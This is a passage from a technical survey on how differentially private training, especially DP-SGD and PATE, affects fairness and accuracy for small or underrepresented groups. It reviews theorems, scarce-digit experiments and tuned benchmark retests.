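At ε = 0.1 the learner still has good overall accuracy, but it does little better than chance on rare subpopulations. Its accuracy on common subpopulations does not drop, because the majority of 10,000 labels is still correct after some are flipped.

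Sanyal and colleagues prove general results that apply to any private algorithm. One theorem shows that, for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are data distributions on which a private learner has an overall error under 2.5% and a minority error at least 50 percentage points higher. The theorem assumes that the learner never errs on a subpopulation that appears more than once. No private learner can fully meet this assumption when labels are unpredictable, because group privacy at ε = 1 limits accuracy to 88% on a subpopulation with two records. A second theorem allows some of these errors, but the minimum gap it guarantees is much smaller. With two equally likely labels and a minority share of 20%, that minimum is no more than 13 points.

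The proof of that theorem rests on a lemma about single subpopulations. When two labels are equally likely, a private learner must get a subpopulation wrong with probability above one sixth if the training data contains fewer than about 0.69/ε records from it. At ε = 0.1, that means fewer than six records. The threshold also has a cap that depends on δ, which is 13 records at δ = 10⁻⁶, however small ε is. So the theorem covers a group of hundreds if it breaks up into subpopulations with a few records each, but not if its members all share one pattern.

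These gaps are for the private model alone, so they include any gap a non-private model would also have. In the table, the non-private learner already does 18 points worse on rare subpopulations than on common ones, because more than a third of the rare ones never appear in its training data. Subpopulation size also doesn't fully determine the effect of private training. Sanyal and colleagues divided photographs of celebrities into small subpopulations by two different sets of attributes, with nearly the same sizes under both. Private training greatly widened the gap for small subpopulations under one set but not under the other.

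They also proved that very strict privacy limits the gap but lowers accuracy for everyone. In a dataset of 100,000 records like the one above, "very strict" means an ε of about 0.00008. The theorem is weak, since with two equally likely labels it lowers the largest possible gap only from 80 points to 67. The trade-off was clearer in their experiments on synthetic data and a standard set of small photographs. At very low ε, the gap was small because the model was barely better than a trivial one. As ε rose and the model became useful, the gap widened, then narrowed again as ε rose further.

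### When certainty about fairness is impossible

A stronger claim is that privacy and fairness are incompatible. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded that DP sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for a learner that knows the whole population. Others cite them for the result that a learner can do no better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, if it satisfies DP with δ = 0 and always outputs a classifier with equal opportunity, whatever the population. Equal opportunity is the half of equalised odds that concerns people whose true answer is yes.

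Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof and proved a stronger version, which also covers approximate fairness and most other group measures. His argument runs as follows:

1. With δ = 0, an outcome that is possible on one dataset must be possible on its neighbours, because e^ε times zero is still zero.
2. A chain of neighbours connects any population to any other, so a classifier that the learner might output for one population is one that it might output for all of them.
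3. If the learner must always be fair, each classifier that it might output has to be fair on every population.
4. Any classifier that is not constant fails this test. If it rejects some applicant from one group and accepts some applicant from the other, there is a population in which nearly all applicants like the rejected one would have repaid a loan and nearly all like the accepted one would not.

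The theorem applies to DP in general, but it rules out a guarantee that developers rarely need, which is fairness with certainty, even on populations as contrived as the one in step 4. Agarwal suggests that limiting the allowed populations, or asking for fairness only with high probability, might change the answer. Cummings and colleagues proved in the same paper that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm that is also useful. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine equalised odds with DP, with δ above zero.

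Fairness and accuracy can also conflict without privacy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that on some populations no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than the best one that gives everyone the same answer. One of their examples, recast here as a loan decision, has two groups of equal size. In group A, three quarters of applicants have a 45% chance of repaying and the rest have a 75% chance. In group B, half have a 75% chance and half have an 80% chance. The most accurate rule refuses only the applicants with a 45% chance and is right 68.75% of the time, but it turns away 64% of those in group A who would have repaid and none in group B. Rules that satisfy equal opportunity are right at most 65% of the time, which is the accuracy of lending to everyone. This can happen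 only when people with the same recorded features have different outcomes, as they usually do.

*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) studies the exponential mechanism, a private method that chooses at random among candidates but favours those with higher scores. The paper identifies conditions under which this mechanism also gives perfect equal opportunity. This fairness comes with lower accuracy, because stricter privacy makes the selection closer to uniformly random.

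### Why the effect fades in large datasets

By contrast, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) proved in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that, for a fixed kind of simple model, the fairness of the private version approaches that of the non-private one as the amount of data grows.

Their proof has two parts. A model's margin on an example is its score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label. Changing the parameters slightly can flip a prediction only where the margin is small, so the change in a group's accuracy is at most the distance between the two models times a factor χ, which is large when the model is unsure about many members of the group. The distance itself comes from the privacy noise and is proportional to √D / (n · ε), where D is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Together these give

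change in fairness ≤ constant · χ · √D / (n · ε)

Doubling the data halves the bound, and halving ε doubles it. The bound covers accuracy gaps, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. For a logistic regression with 39 features on 182,339 celebrity photographs at ε = 1, the bound was about 10 percentage points and holds with 99% probability. On about 1.5 million census records with 10 features, the bound was below 0.3 percentage points.

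Under this bound, privacy cannot make such a model much less fair or much fairer when there is enough data. If the non-private model is biased, the private one will be about equally biased. This counts against the claim that DP reduces bias when data is plentiful, which is also when private training loses the least accuracy.

The theorem covers two methods, adding noise to a finished model and a version of DP-SGD. Both need a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which rules out ordinary neural networks. This version of DP-SGD does not clip gradients, because the proof assumes that none can exceed a known length, so it avoids the distortion from clipping that causes much of the harm to small groups. The result also applies most directly to fairness on the training data. For new people, Mangold and colleagues add a sampling error that grows as a group's share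 of the records shrinks. This error is ten times as large for a group with 1% of the records as for a group with all of them.

The theorem is consistent with the long-tail results because a long tail makes the margins vanish. In a logistic regression with regularisation strength μ and a separate weight for each subpopulation, a subpopulation with one record gets a weight of only about 1/(2μn). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise required for privacy on that weight has a standard deviation of about 10.6/(μn). Both shrink as n grows, but the noise stays about 21 times as large as the weight. More data therefore helps a small group only if it includes more examples of the same cases, not just more kinds of case.

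### The feature-to-noise ratio

Neural networks require a different analysis, which Xu and Chen provide for DP-SGD with clipping. Each of their examples consists of a feature patch and a patch of random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, which marks the minority. The network's first layer has m units for each class. A unit multiplies a patch by its weights and replaces a negative result with zero, and the second layer averages the units' outputs.

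The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, F = ‖u‖ / σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the length of a group's feature and σₙ the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to an update. The clipping factor is Λ = C / (‖u‖ + σₚ√d), where C is the clipping bound, σₚ the noise level in the data and d the length of a patch. With γ for the group's share of the data, T for the number of steps and constants left out, the test loss of a group is at most the sum of three terms:

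- Vanishing error: e^(−Λγ‖u‖²T/m) · (loss at the start)
- Generalisation error: 1 / (√n · γ · Λ)
- Privacy error: m / (Λ · γ · F)

The vanishing error is the part due to what the network has not yet learned. It falls with every step, but its exponent contains γ, so a group with 5% of the data needs 19 times as many steps as one with 95% to make the same progress. Public pretraining can reduce the number of steps needed by lowering the initial loss. The generalisation error comes from the random patches in a finite dataset. It contains no privacy noise, but it also grows as γ shrinks, as error ordinarily does when a group has less data.

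The privacy error doubles when a group's share halves. It also grows with training time, because keeping to a fixed privacy budget over T steps requires more noise at each step as T increases, with σₙ rising as √T. Longer training lets the minority catch up but increases the noise for everyone, and a stopping point that suits the majority may be too early for the minority.

The formula can separate the effects of group size and feature strength, which Xu and Chen's experiment on artificial data could not. With their settings, the predicted privacy error is about 13 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. The group's smaller share accounts for a factor of 4 and its weaker feature for a factor of about 3.3. In a test on real images, they weakened the feature by shrinking the object within each picture and padding the space around it. At ε = 3, accuracy on handwritten digits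 fell from 97% to 86% when padding reached 75%. This is consistent with the theory, but small objects are harder for non-private models too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of privacy.

The theorem assumes that features are longer than both kinds of noise, that batches are a fixed fraction of the dataset and that the loss never reaches zero on any example. The matching lower bound on the expected loss subtracts a term that also grows as γ shrinks. The bound is therefore informative only when the privacy noise is large compared with 1/√n, regardless of group size.

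### When noise helps

Xu and Chen contrast their result with a theorem in which privacy noise improves a model. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that theorem for a similar two-layer network in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*. They show that ordinary gradient descent can fit the training data almost perfectly and still get at least 11% of new examples wrong, because it memorises the random patch in each example and barely learns the signal. With added noise and early stopping, the same network can learn the signal and predict well while satisfying a meaningful privacy guarantee. They suggest that the noise may act as regularisation.

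The two theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Xu and Chen | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A common and a rare one in each class | One signal that all examples share |
| Groups | Unequal shares | None, and balanced labels |
| Clipping | Yes | No |
| Batches | A fixed fraction of the data | All the data at every step |
| Input size | Can be moderate | Must exceed the square of the number of examples |
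| Signal | Stronger than the noise | Weak, but within set limits |

With the 450 examples in Xu and Chen's experiment, the condition on input size would require patches of more than 200,000 values, but their patches had 100. Shi and colleagues state that they chose the setting to show that privacy can improve accuracy in some cases, and that their limits on the signal are not meant to guide practice. The benefit does not extend to all closely related networks. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses a two-layer network in which private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training and memorised noise persists under DP.

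Feldman's long-tail argument and the theorem of Shi and colleagues both concern models that memorise individual examples. In Shi and colleagues' data the model memorises pure noise, so preventing memorisation can only help. In Feldman's data it memorises the labels of rare cases, which it cannot learn any other way. Shi and colleagues' data contain no minority, so their theorem gives no reason to expect a smaller gap between groups. It would support the claim that DP reduces bias only if an ordinary model's errors on a small group came from fitting accidental details of the group's few examples, and if those examples shared a signal strong enough to survive the noise added by DP training.

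## Experiments that shrink one group on purpose

The theorems describe invented data or simplified models. To see how scarcity affects a real model, researchers have removed most of one group's examples from a dataset and trained the same model on the rest, with and without DP. Most of these experiments were run between 2019 and 2021 on models that are small and old by current standards. The results are therefore good evidence of what scarcity does under DP-SGD, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

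### Five hundred 8s

In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the best-known of these experiments, on handwritten digits. They chose 8 as the scarce digit because their ordinary model missed it more often than any other, mistaking it for a 9 or a 3. They cut its training images from 5,851 to 500 and compared it with 2, which the model seldom confused with 8. Their network had only 431,000 parameters, and they trained it with a clipping bound of 1 and ε = 6.23.

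Without privacy, the model got 99% of the 2s and 97% of the 8s right. With DP-SGD, it got 98% of the 2s and 77% of the 8s right, so the gap between the common digit and the scarce one grew from 2 points to 21.

Clipping alone and noise alone did much less harm, each leaving accuracy on the 8s at 93%. If the two losses of 4 points had added up, the private model would have reached 89%. Its accuracy was 12 points lower than that because clipping and noise were combined. At the end of training, the average gradient for the 8s still had a norm of about 110, against 11 for the other digits, so the model was far from fitting the 8s.

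Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then varied the settings of this small network one at a time. They tested several noise levels, each with the clipping bound that worked best for it. The gap between the two digits was at least 20 points at every privacy budget they tried, and under 3 points without differential privacy.

Larger batches narrowed the gap because each one holds more 8s while the noise stays the same. But doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps weakens privacy, raising ε by a factor of about 1.4. Overall accuracy also stayed below the ordinary model's.

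With longer training, the private model's accuracy levelled off below the non-private model's while ε kept rising. The number of 8s affected both models, and the effect became pronounced when only 50 images remained.

### The same test with the 8s restored

A control that Xu and colleagues ran in 2020 on the same small network gives the clearest evidence that scarcity causes the accuracy loss. With 500 images of the digit 8, private training lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on the 2s and 68.1 points on the 8s. With all 5,851 images of the 8 restored, it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on the 2s and 7.2 on the 8s. The network, clipping bound and noise multiplier were the same, and ε differed only slightly (6.55 and 6.23). The much larger loss on the 8s therefore came from removing most of their examples, not from the digit being especially hard to learn privately.

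Esipova and colleagues repeated the scarce-digit test in 2022, again on a small network, and averaged five runs. The effect had the same direction in all three studies but differed in size.

| Study | ε | Accuracy on 2, without and with DP | Accuracy on 8, without and with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 6.23 | 99% and 98% | 97% and 77% |
| Xu and colleagues | 6.55 | 99% and 92% | 93% and 25% |
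| Esipova and colleagues | 5.90 | 98% and 89% | 84% and 26% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from the learning rate. Xu and colleagues used 0.01, a fifth of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's rate. They also tried larger clipping bounds, which leave ε unchanged.

| Clipping bound | Points lost on 2 | Points lost on 8 | Private accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 25% |
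| 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 60% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 | 79% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 82% |

When nearly all gradients are longer than the bound, raising the bound from 1 to 5 multiplies the clipped gradients and the noise by five, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05. With a bound of 5, accuracy on the 8s was 82%, close to the 77% that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reached with their higher rate. The 68-point loss therefore occurred largely because the model's steps were too small for it to learn the 8s before training ended.

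Even at the best bound, the scarce digit lost about seven times as many points as the common one. Demelius and colleagues later measured a gap of 9 points between the two digits without privacy and 36 points with a private model at ε = 5, even after tuning.

### Faces, tweets and species

A rare digit is a case of class imbalance, whereas people in a small demographic group usually have the same range of labels as everyone else. Several tasks in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 paper are closer to the demographic case, and they use models with 5 to 27 million parameters.

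One experiment used 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people to train a network to classify gender, with a target of ε below 10. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The test set held 5,000 images in the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. With so few faces, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different collection of photographs, so part of the loss may reflect differences between the collections.

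They also trained a model to classify age from 60,000 faces and compared 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most for the groups on which the ordinary model was already least accurate. They removed no data in this experiment, so the smaller groups may also have been harder to classify for reasons other than their size.

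In the tweet experiment, models learned to classify posts as positive or negative from 60,000 posts in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Both private models, with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, learned the standard posts almost perfectly and lost far more accuracy than the ordinary model on the African-American English ones. Private training had failed to match the ordinary model on the original task after two days, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier by adding a special emoji to 90% of the posts, chosen by sentiment and dialect. A model could then get most posts right by learning what four emojis meant, two of which appeared in only about 450 posts each. The experiment shows that private training learns rare symbols badly, but it reveals little about how well a model classifies posts in a dialect.

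The species task used 60,000 photographs of plants and animals in eight classes, from 20,574 birds down to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67 the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, because both models recognised them well even though they had relatively few photographs. Private training was so slow that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov completed it with only one combination of settings.

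### Reddit users with tiny vocabularies

In one experiment from the same paper, private training did much better than ordinary training for some users. The experiment trained a language model with 10 million parameters to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. It used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own posts and sends back only the changes. A server clips each participant's changes, averages them and adds noise, so the privacy guarantee covers a whole person instead of a single post.

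The private and ordinary models both predicted about 18% of words correctly overall. The private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with extremely small ones.

The private model did better for users who seemed to have tiny vocabularies because of how Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had prepared the text. They kept the 50,000 most frequent words and replaced everything else, including emojis and special symbols, with a single placeholder. These users mostly posted emojis and symbols, so their posts had become long strings of the placeholder. The private model predicted the most popular words more often than the ordinary model did, and for these users such guesses were nearly always right, even though it had not learned anything more about how they write.

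The experiment is also weak evidence about privacy itself. The paper's formula gives noise of only about 1% of the clipping bound, compared with 80% in the digit experiment. The privacy guarantee was therefore extremely weak, and any difference between the models came mainly from clipping.

### From 9,000 men to 30

In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand and Singh (2020) varied the imbalance much more finely. They took a network pretrained on public photographs and trained it to detect smiles in 30,000 pictures of celebrities. The five versions of the dataset had 9,000, 6,000, 3,000, 300 and 30 men, and women made up the rest. Half the people in each version were smiling. They trained on each version without privacy and at three privacy budgets, ε = 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15.

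The accuracy gap between women and men hardly changed as the number of men fell from 9,000 to 300, and widened sharply only at 30, or 0.1% of the data. Private training at the two looser budgets widened the gap somewhat even with 9,000 men, which Farrand and Singh take as proof that mild imbalance is enough to cause harm. But if scarcity were the reason, the gap should have kept growing as the number of men fell to 300. More likely, men's smiles were harder for the model to detect, however many men were in the data.

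Farrand and Singh report that when men were 30% of the data, the added disparity was 5.1% at ε = 16.2 and 5.2% at ε = 4.98. When men were 0.1% of the data, it was 19% and 52%. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If they are percentage points, a gap of 52 would mean the model was right about fewer than half of the men on a yes-or-no question, so that figure calls for caution.

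The model can learn to detect men's smiles largely from women's, which probably explains why 300 men were enough when 500 images of the digit 8 were not. Public pretraining, which the digit networks did not have, may also have helped.

The strictest budget (ε = 1.15) gave the narrowest gaps, close to those of the non-private model, except at the most extreme imbalance. The cause was levelling down, as overall accuracy with 10% men fell from 91.7% without privacy to 87.5% at ε = 16.2, 85.6% at ε = 4.98 and 71.1% at ε = 1.15. Farrand and Singh suggest that heavy noise hides the signal in the gradients, so that all examples have a similar effect on training, and they call the resulting classifier almost random. That overstates it a little, since guessing would score 50% and the private model kept about half of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

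Other fairness measures did not all follow the same pattern as the accuracy gap. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both got worse at high imbalance for every privacy budget. At the most extreme imbalance, though, the model with the strictest privacy budget did better than the others on demographic parity and worse on equal opportunity.

### When the larger group loses more

Xu and colleagues also trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict income from two sets of census records, the US Adult set and a Dutch one. They first used each set as it was, then changed its balance of men and women.

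| Data | Men | Women | ε | Points lost by men | Points lost by women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 3.99 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 2.66 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.29 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the Adult data, differentially private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, even though there were twice as many men, and this remained true when the groups were made equal in size. Men also lost more accuracy in the original Dutch data, where the two groups were the same size. Xu and colleagues found that men had larger gradients in both datasets.

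The Adult result has a simpler explanation as well. According to Demelius and colleagues, 31% of the men in this dataset and 12% of the women are high earners, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be right for 69% of men and 88% of women. The private model of Xu and colleagues was right for 68.7% of men and 88.4% of women. The accuracy gap is real, but the model had apparently learned little beyond predicting the most common answer, which is wrong more often for men because more of them earn a high income.

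Cutting the number of Dutch women to a third reversed the pattern. Women went from losing 4.7 points to losing 24, and the private model was right for 47% of them, which is worse than chance. Shrinking a group that private training harms relatively little can therefore make it the most harmed group, on demographic data as well as on digits. The Adult data show, however, that group size does not always determine which group is harmed most.

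### Does the effect belong to DP or to DP-SGD?

All these private models used DP-SGD or its federated relative, so the harm could come from the privacy guarantee or from how the algorithm achieves it. The clipping experiments suggest that the algorithm causes much of it. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on the scarce 8s from 25% to 82% by changing one setting while keeping ε at 6.55. Esipova and colleagues kept ε at 5.90 and replaced ordinary clipping with a rule that shortens nearly all gradients by the same factor. Accuracy rose from 26% to 66% on the 8s and from 89% to 92% on the 2s. At these budgets, the group privacy limit is too loose to explain the loss.

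Another way to separate the two is to use a private method that does not clip gradients at all. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) works by voting:

1. Split the sensitive records into separate parts and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled example from a public dataset and count their votes for each label.
3. Add random noise to the counts and choose the label with the highest noisy count.
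4. Train a new model, the student, on the public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Each record belongs to one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides a change of that size.

Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on small networks in *DP-SGD vs PATE*. They trained on handwritten digits, with 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit, at privacy budgets of ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. Both methods were less accurate on the 8s than on the other digits, but PATE's accuracy on the 8s was roughly twice that of DP-SGD at the same ε and varied less between runs. They suggest that PATE does better because its teachers train without noise, and because teachers trained on different data make different mistakes that partly cancel out in the vote.

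The comparison favours PATE in two ways. PATE learns from public data that DP-SGD does not get, as Uniyal and colleagues acknowledge. Their DP-SGD model also used a learning rate of 0.01, the same low rate at which Xu and colleagues saw their largest losses. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) reports a more even comparison, but it measures overall accuracy and not gaps between groups. There, a version of DP-SGD pretrained on PATE's public data scored about one point lower than a version of PATE on handwritten digits and 8 to 13 points higher on photographs of house numbers.

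Uniyal and colleagues also tested images of house numbers, with 2,500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. Both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. Random guessing would get 10% right, and 2,500 images are plenty for an ordinary model, so both private models had probably learned too little for a useful comparison.

PATE has a difficulty of its own with scarce groups, which shows in the number of teachers. The 500 images of an 8 give each of 10 teachers 50 examples, each of 50 teachers 10, and each of 250 teachers only 2. Uniyal and colleagues found that 10 teachers gave the fairest result, and that accuracy on the 8s fell close to zero with 250. A small ensemble is more vulnerable to noise, however. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, calculated the probability that noise changes the result of a unanimous vote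 by k teachers:

1 − Φ(k / (√2 · σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each count, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. With two possible labels and σ = 50, noise overturns 24% of unanimous votes among 50 teachers, 1.7% among 150 and 0.02% among 250. Adding teachers therefore makes the vote less vulnerable to noise but leaves each teacher with fewer examples of a scarce group.

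The same reasoning shows why PATE can harm groups unequally even when they are the same size. When teachers split their votes between two labels, the margin between the labels replaces k in the formula. Among 150 teachers, a vote of 80 to 70 has a margin of 10, and noise overturns it 44% of the time. Teachers disagree most about examples near the decision boundary, so a group with many such examples gets more wrong labels, and the student learns from them. Tran and Fioretto observed these unequal losses in small networks trained on four tables of personal data and a set of face photographs. Their proofs assume a simpler, convex loss. Unequal harm can therefore occur without gradient clipping, although DP-SGD appears to add a good deal of its own.

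Training the student on the noisy share of votes for each label, instead of on the winning label, reduced the harm without more privacy budget or knowledge of anyone's group. With vote shares, noise on a close vote shifts a weight instead of flipping the answer. On credit card records and on faces, this narrowed the difference in excess risk between groups, and accuracy was as good or better.

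## Tests on benchmark data with tuned hyperparameters

In most of those experiments, the researchers chose training settings, or hyperparameters, that suited a non-private model and reused them for the private one. These included the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that this puts the private model at a disadvantage, because clipping and noise change which settings work best. Researchers who reuse the old settings may therefore blame DP for harm caused by poorly chosen hyperparameters. The scarce-digit experiments support this objection, since increasing one hyperparameter, the clipping bound, was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy on the 8s.

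### A search for the best private model

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used five datasets common in fairness research to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult and ACS Income), has a job (ACS Employment), passes the bar exam (LSAC) or is re-arrested (COMPAS). They treated every combination of race and sex as a group, however small, whereas earlier studies had often created a minority by discarding records.

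They searched 288 combinations of learning rate, batch size, depth, optimiser and other settings, each with three clipping bounds for private training, which makes 864 private configurations. They scored each by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and rotates. The configuration with the highest AUC won. They then compared three models, each trained ten times:

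- a non-private model with its own best settings
- an untuned private model with those same settings and ε = 27
- a tuned private model with the best private settings and ε = 5 for the final training run

They gave the untuned model the larger privacy budget because they estimated that the tuned model's hyperparameter search and final run had together used ε = 27. The tuned model still had the higher AUC on all five datasets. On COMPAS, its AUC was 0.686, while the untuned model's was 0.535, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

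The table compares the non-private model with the tuned private one. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, in points out of 100. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.6 → 90.1 | 12.6 → 18.4 | 27.5 → 23.8 | 78.5 → 80.0 | 94.0 → 80.0 |
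| ACS Income | 88.8 → 88.2 | 25.5 → 22.3 | 42.2 → 25.6 | 43.6 → 37.6 | 35.5 → 40.3 |
| ACS Employment | 88.4 → 87.0 | 34.0 → 20.7 | 43.8 → 31.5 | 58.8 → 28.7 | 55.3 → 29.7 |
| LSAC | 83.4 → 79.6 | 4.4 → 5.8 | 30.6 → 16.9 | 25.5 → 19.8 | 16.9 → 22.0 |
| COMPAS | 69.0 → 68.6 | 11.6 → 8.2 | 51.0 → 36.9 | 55.9 → 37.3 | 33.5 → 31.7 |

Fifteen of the 20 gaps are smaller for the private model, but some differences are within the variation between runs. By a Welch's t-test, which takes that variation into account when comparing two averages, 12 gaps shrank, four widened and four did not clearly change. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that gaps typically shrink or "remain negligible". However, the four gaps that did not clearly change were all large, between about 20 and 80 points, and the only small gap, the AUC gap on LSAC, widened.

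### Gaps that depend on a handful of people

Keeping every natural group makes the data realistic, but it means the groups with the best and worst results are often tiny. On Adult, the equalised odds gap of 80 points comes from six women. Only one of the 42 women in the test data whose race is recorded as "Other" earned over $50,000, and the tuned private model missed her in all ten runs, a success rate of 0%. It found four of the five high earners among American Indian women, a rate of 80%.

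Santana de Oliveira and colleagues present the two ACS datasets as the clearest cases of reduced bias, but they also appear to have tested the non-private and tuned private models on different people. For women in one small American Indian category of ACS Employment, the non-private model's reported rates are consistent with a test group of 13, three of them employed, while the tuned private model's rates are consistent with a group of 11, eight of them employed. For a group this small, that difference alone could move a gap by tens of points.

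Ten groups in each ACS dataset have more than 250 people in the test data, so their rates are more reliable. Among these groups, the gap in the rate of "yes" predictions hardly changed on ACS Income, going from 21 to 20 points, and widened from 17 to 23 points on ACS Employment. The large reductions in demographic parity gaps on these datasets therefore came from the smallest groups, whose rates are the least reliable.

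### Scores for each group

The results on LSAC show levelling down. The demographic parity gap nearly halved, yet accuracy fell for all six groups.

| Group | Accuracy | Predicted to pass | Actual failures that the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 76.6% → 73.8% | 69.0% → 81.4% | 59.6% → 40.4% |
| Black men | 74.2% → 70.1% | 59.3% → 78.2% | 65.9% → 41.4% |
| Other women | 82.7% → 81.0% | 86.1% → 89.9% | 43.8% → 33.6% |
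| Other men | 83.4% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 89.4% | 50.7% → 35.7% |
| White women | 86.6% → 84.3% | 89.6% → 94.6% | 41.6% → 22.0% |
| White men | 88.3% → 86.5% | 89.3% → 94.8% | 46.9% → 25.1% |

The private model predicted a pass for more people in every group. White students' predicted pass rate was already near the maximum, so the other groups' rates moved closer to it. But the accuracy gap between white men and Black men grew from 14.1 to 16.4 points.

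The pattern was milder on the Adult dataset, where nine of the ten groups lost accuracy, by at most two points. The demographic parity gap narrowed partly because the model predicted a high income for fewer men in the groups with the highest rates. It identified 49% of the Asian men who earned over $50,000, down from 59%. At the low end, it predicted a high income for more of the women recorded as "Other", and every one of those predictions was wrong.

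The COMPAS results are the strongest support for the claim that DP reduces bias. Overall AUC barely changed, and predictions for different groups moved closer together. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people not re-arrested whom the model predicted would be, fell from 50% to 44% for Black men but rose from 16% to 20% for white women and from 21% to 27% for Black women. The private model may rely less on patterns specific to each group, in line with the regularisation argument. But it also missed more of the Black men who were re-arrested. Black men are the largest group, with 42% of the training records, so their lower false positive rate cannot come from making up for scarce data.

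### The retest on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim again in 2025. They first applied significance tests to the 2023 results and found that even the untuned private models had significantly widened only seven of the 20 gaps. Tuning helped on some datasets, such as ACS Income, but did not significantly reduce the AUC gap on Adult.

For their own experiments, they kept Adult, LSAC, COMPAS and ACS Employment and added two image datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts gender for people with and without glasses. The other is the set of handwritten digits with about 90% of the 8s removed. They compared two groups in each dataset instead of many small ones. For ACS Employment, the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing, and the smaller group made up 2% of the records.

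They set ε = 5 for both tuned and untuned private models. Their search covered four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, two batch sizes, four training lengths, two activation functions, two optimisers and, for private models, three clipping bounds from 0.01 to 1. That gives 128 non-private and 384 private configurations. They tried all of them on the three smaller tables, and random samples of 50 non-private and 150 private configurations on the other datasets. The untuned private model used the best non-private settings with whichever clipping bound worked best, to test whether tuning only that bound is enough.

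Each cell below gives the non-private, untuned private and tuned private result, in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 | 4.8 / 4.7 / 4.7 |
| LSAC | 85.8 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 / under 2.2 | 3.5 / 3.9 / 3.8 |
| COMPAS | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 0.7 |
| ACS Employment | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 3.5 / 4.5 / 4.3 |
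| CelebA | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 7.3 |
| Digits (2 and 8) | 97.8 / 89.8 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 / 1.3 |

Tuning significantly improved the private model's accuracy on all six datasets. Its effect on fairness varied:

- On COMPAS, it removed the harm that private training had done to the accuracy gap, and the tuned private model had a smaller gap than the non-private one. The untuned model had learned almost nothing, since always predicting "no re-arrest" is right 52% of the time. But the equalised odds gap was wider for the tuned private model than for the non-private one, at 28.5 points against 24.4.
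- On Adult, it narrowed the accuracy gap slightly but not to the non-private level. It did bring the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps back to that level.
- On LSAC, it narrowed an accuracy gap that was only about two points to begin with.
- On CelebA, the accuracy gap stayed almost four points wider than without privacy, though the AUC gap narrowed a little.
- On the digits, accuracy on the scarce 8s remained far behind even after tuning.
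- On ACS Employment, tuning improved no fairness measure. The equalised odds gap between people with and without difficulty seeing was 41.8 points without privacy and about 47.6 with it, tuned or not.

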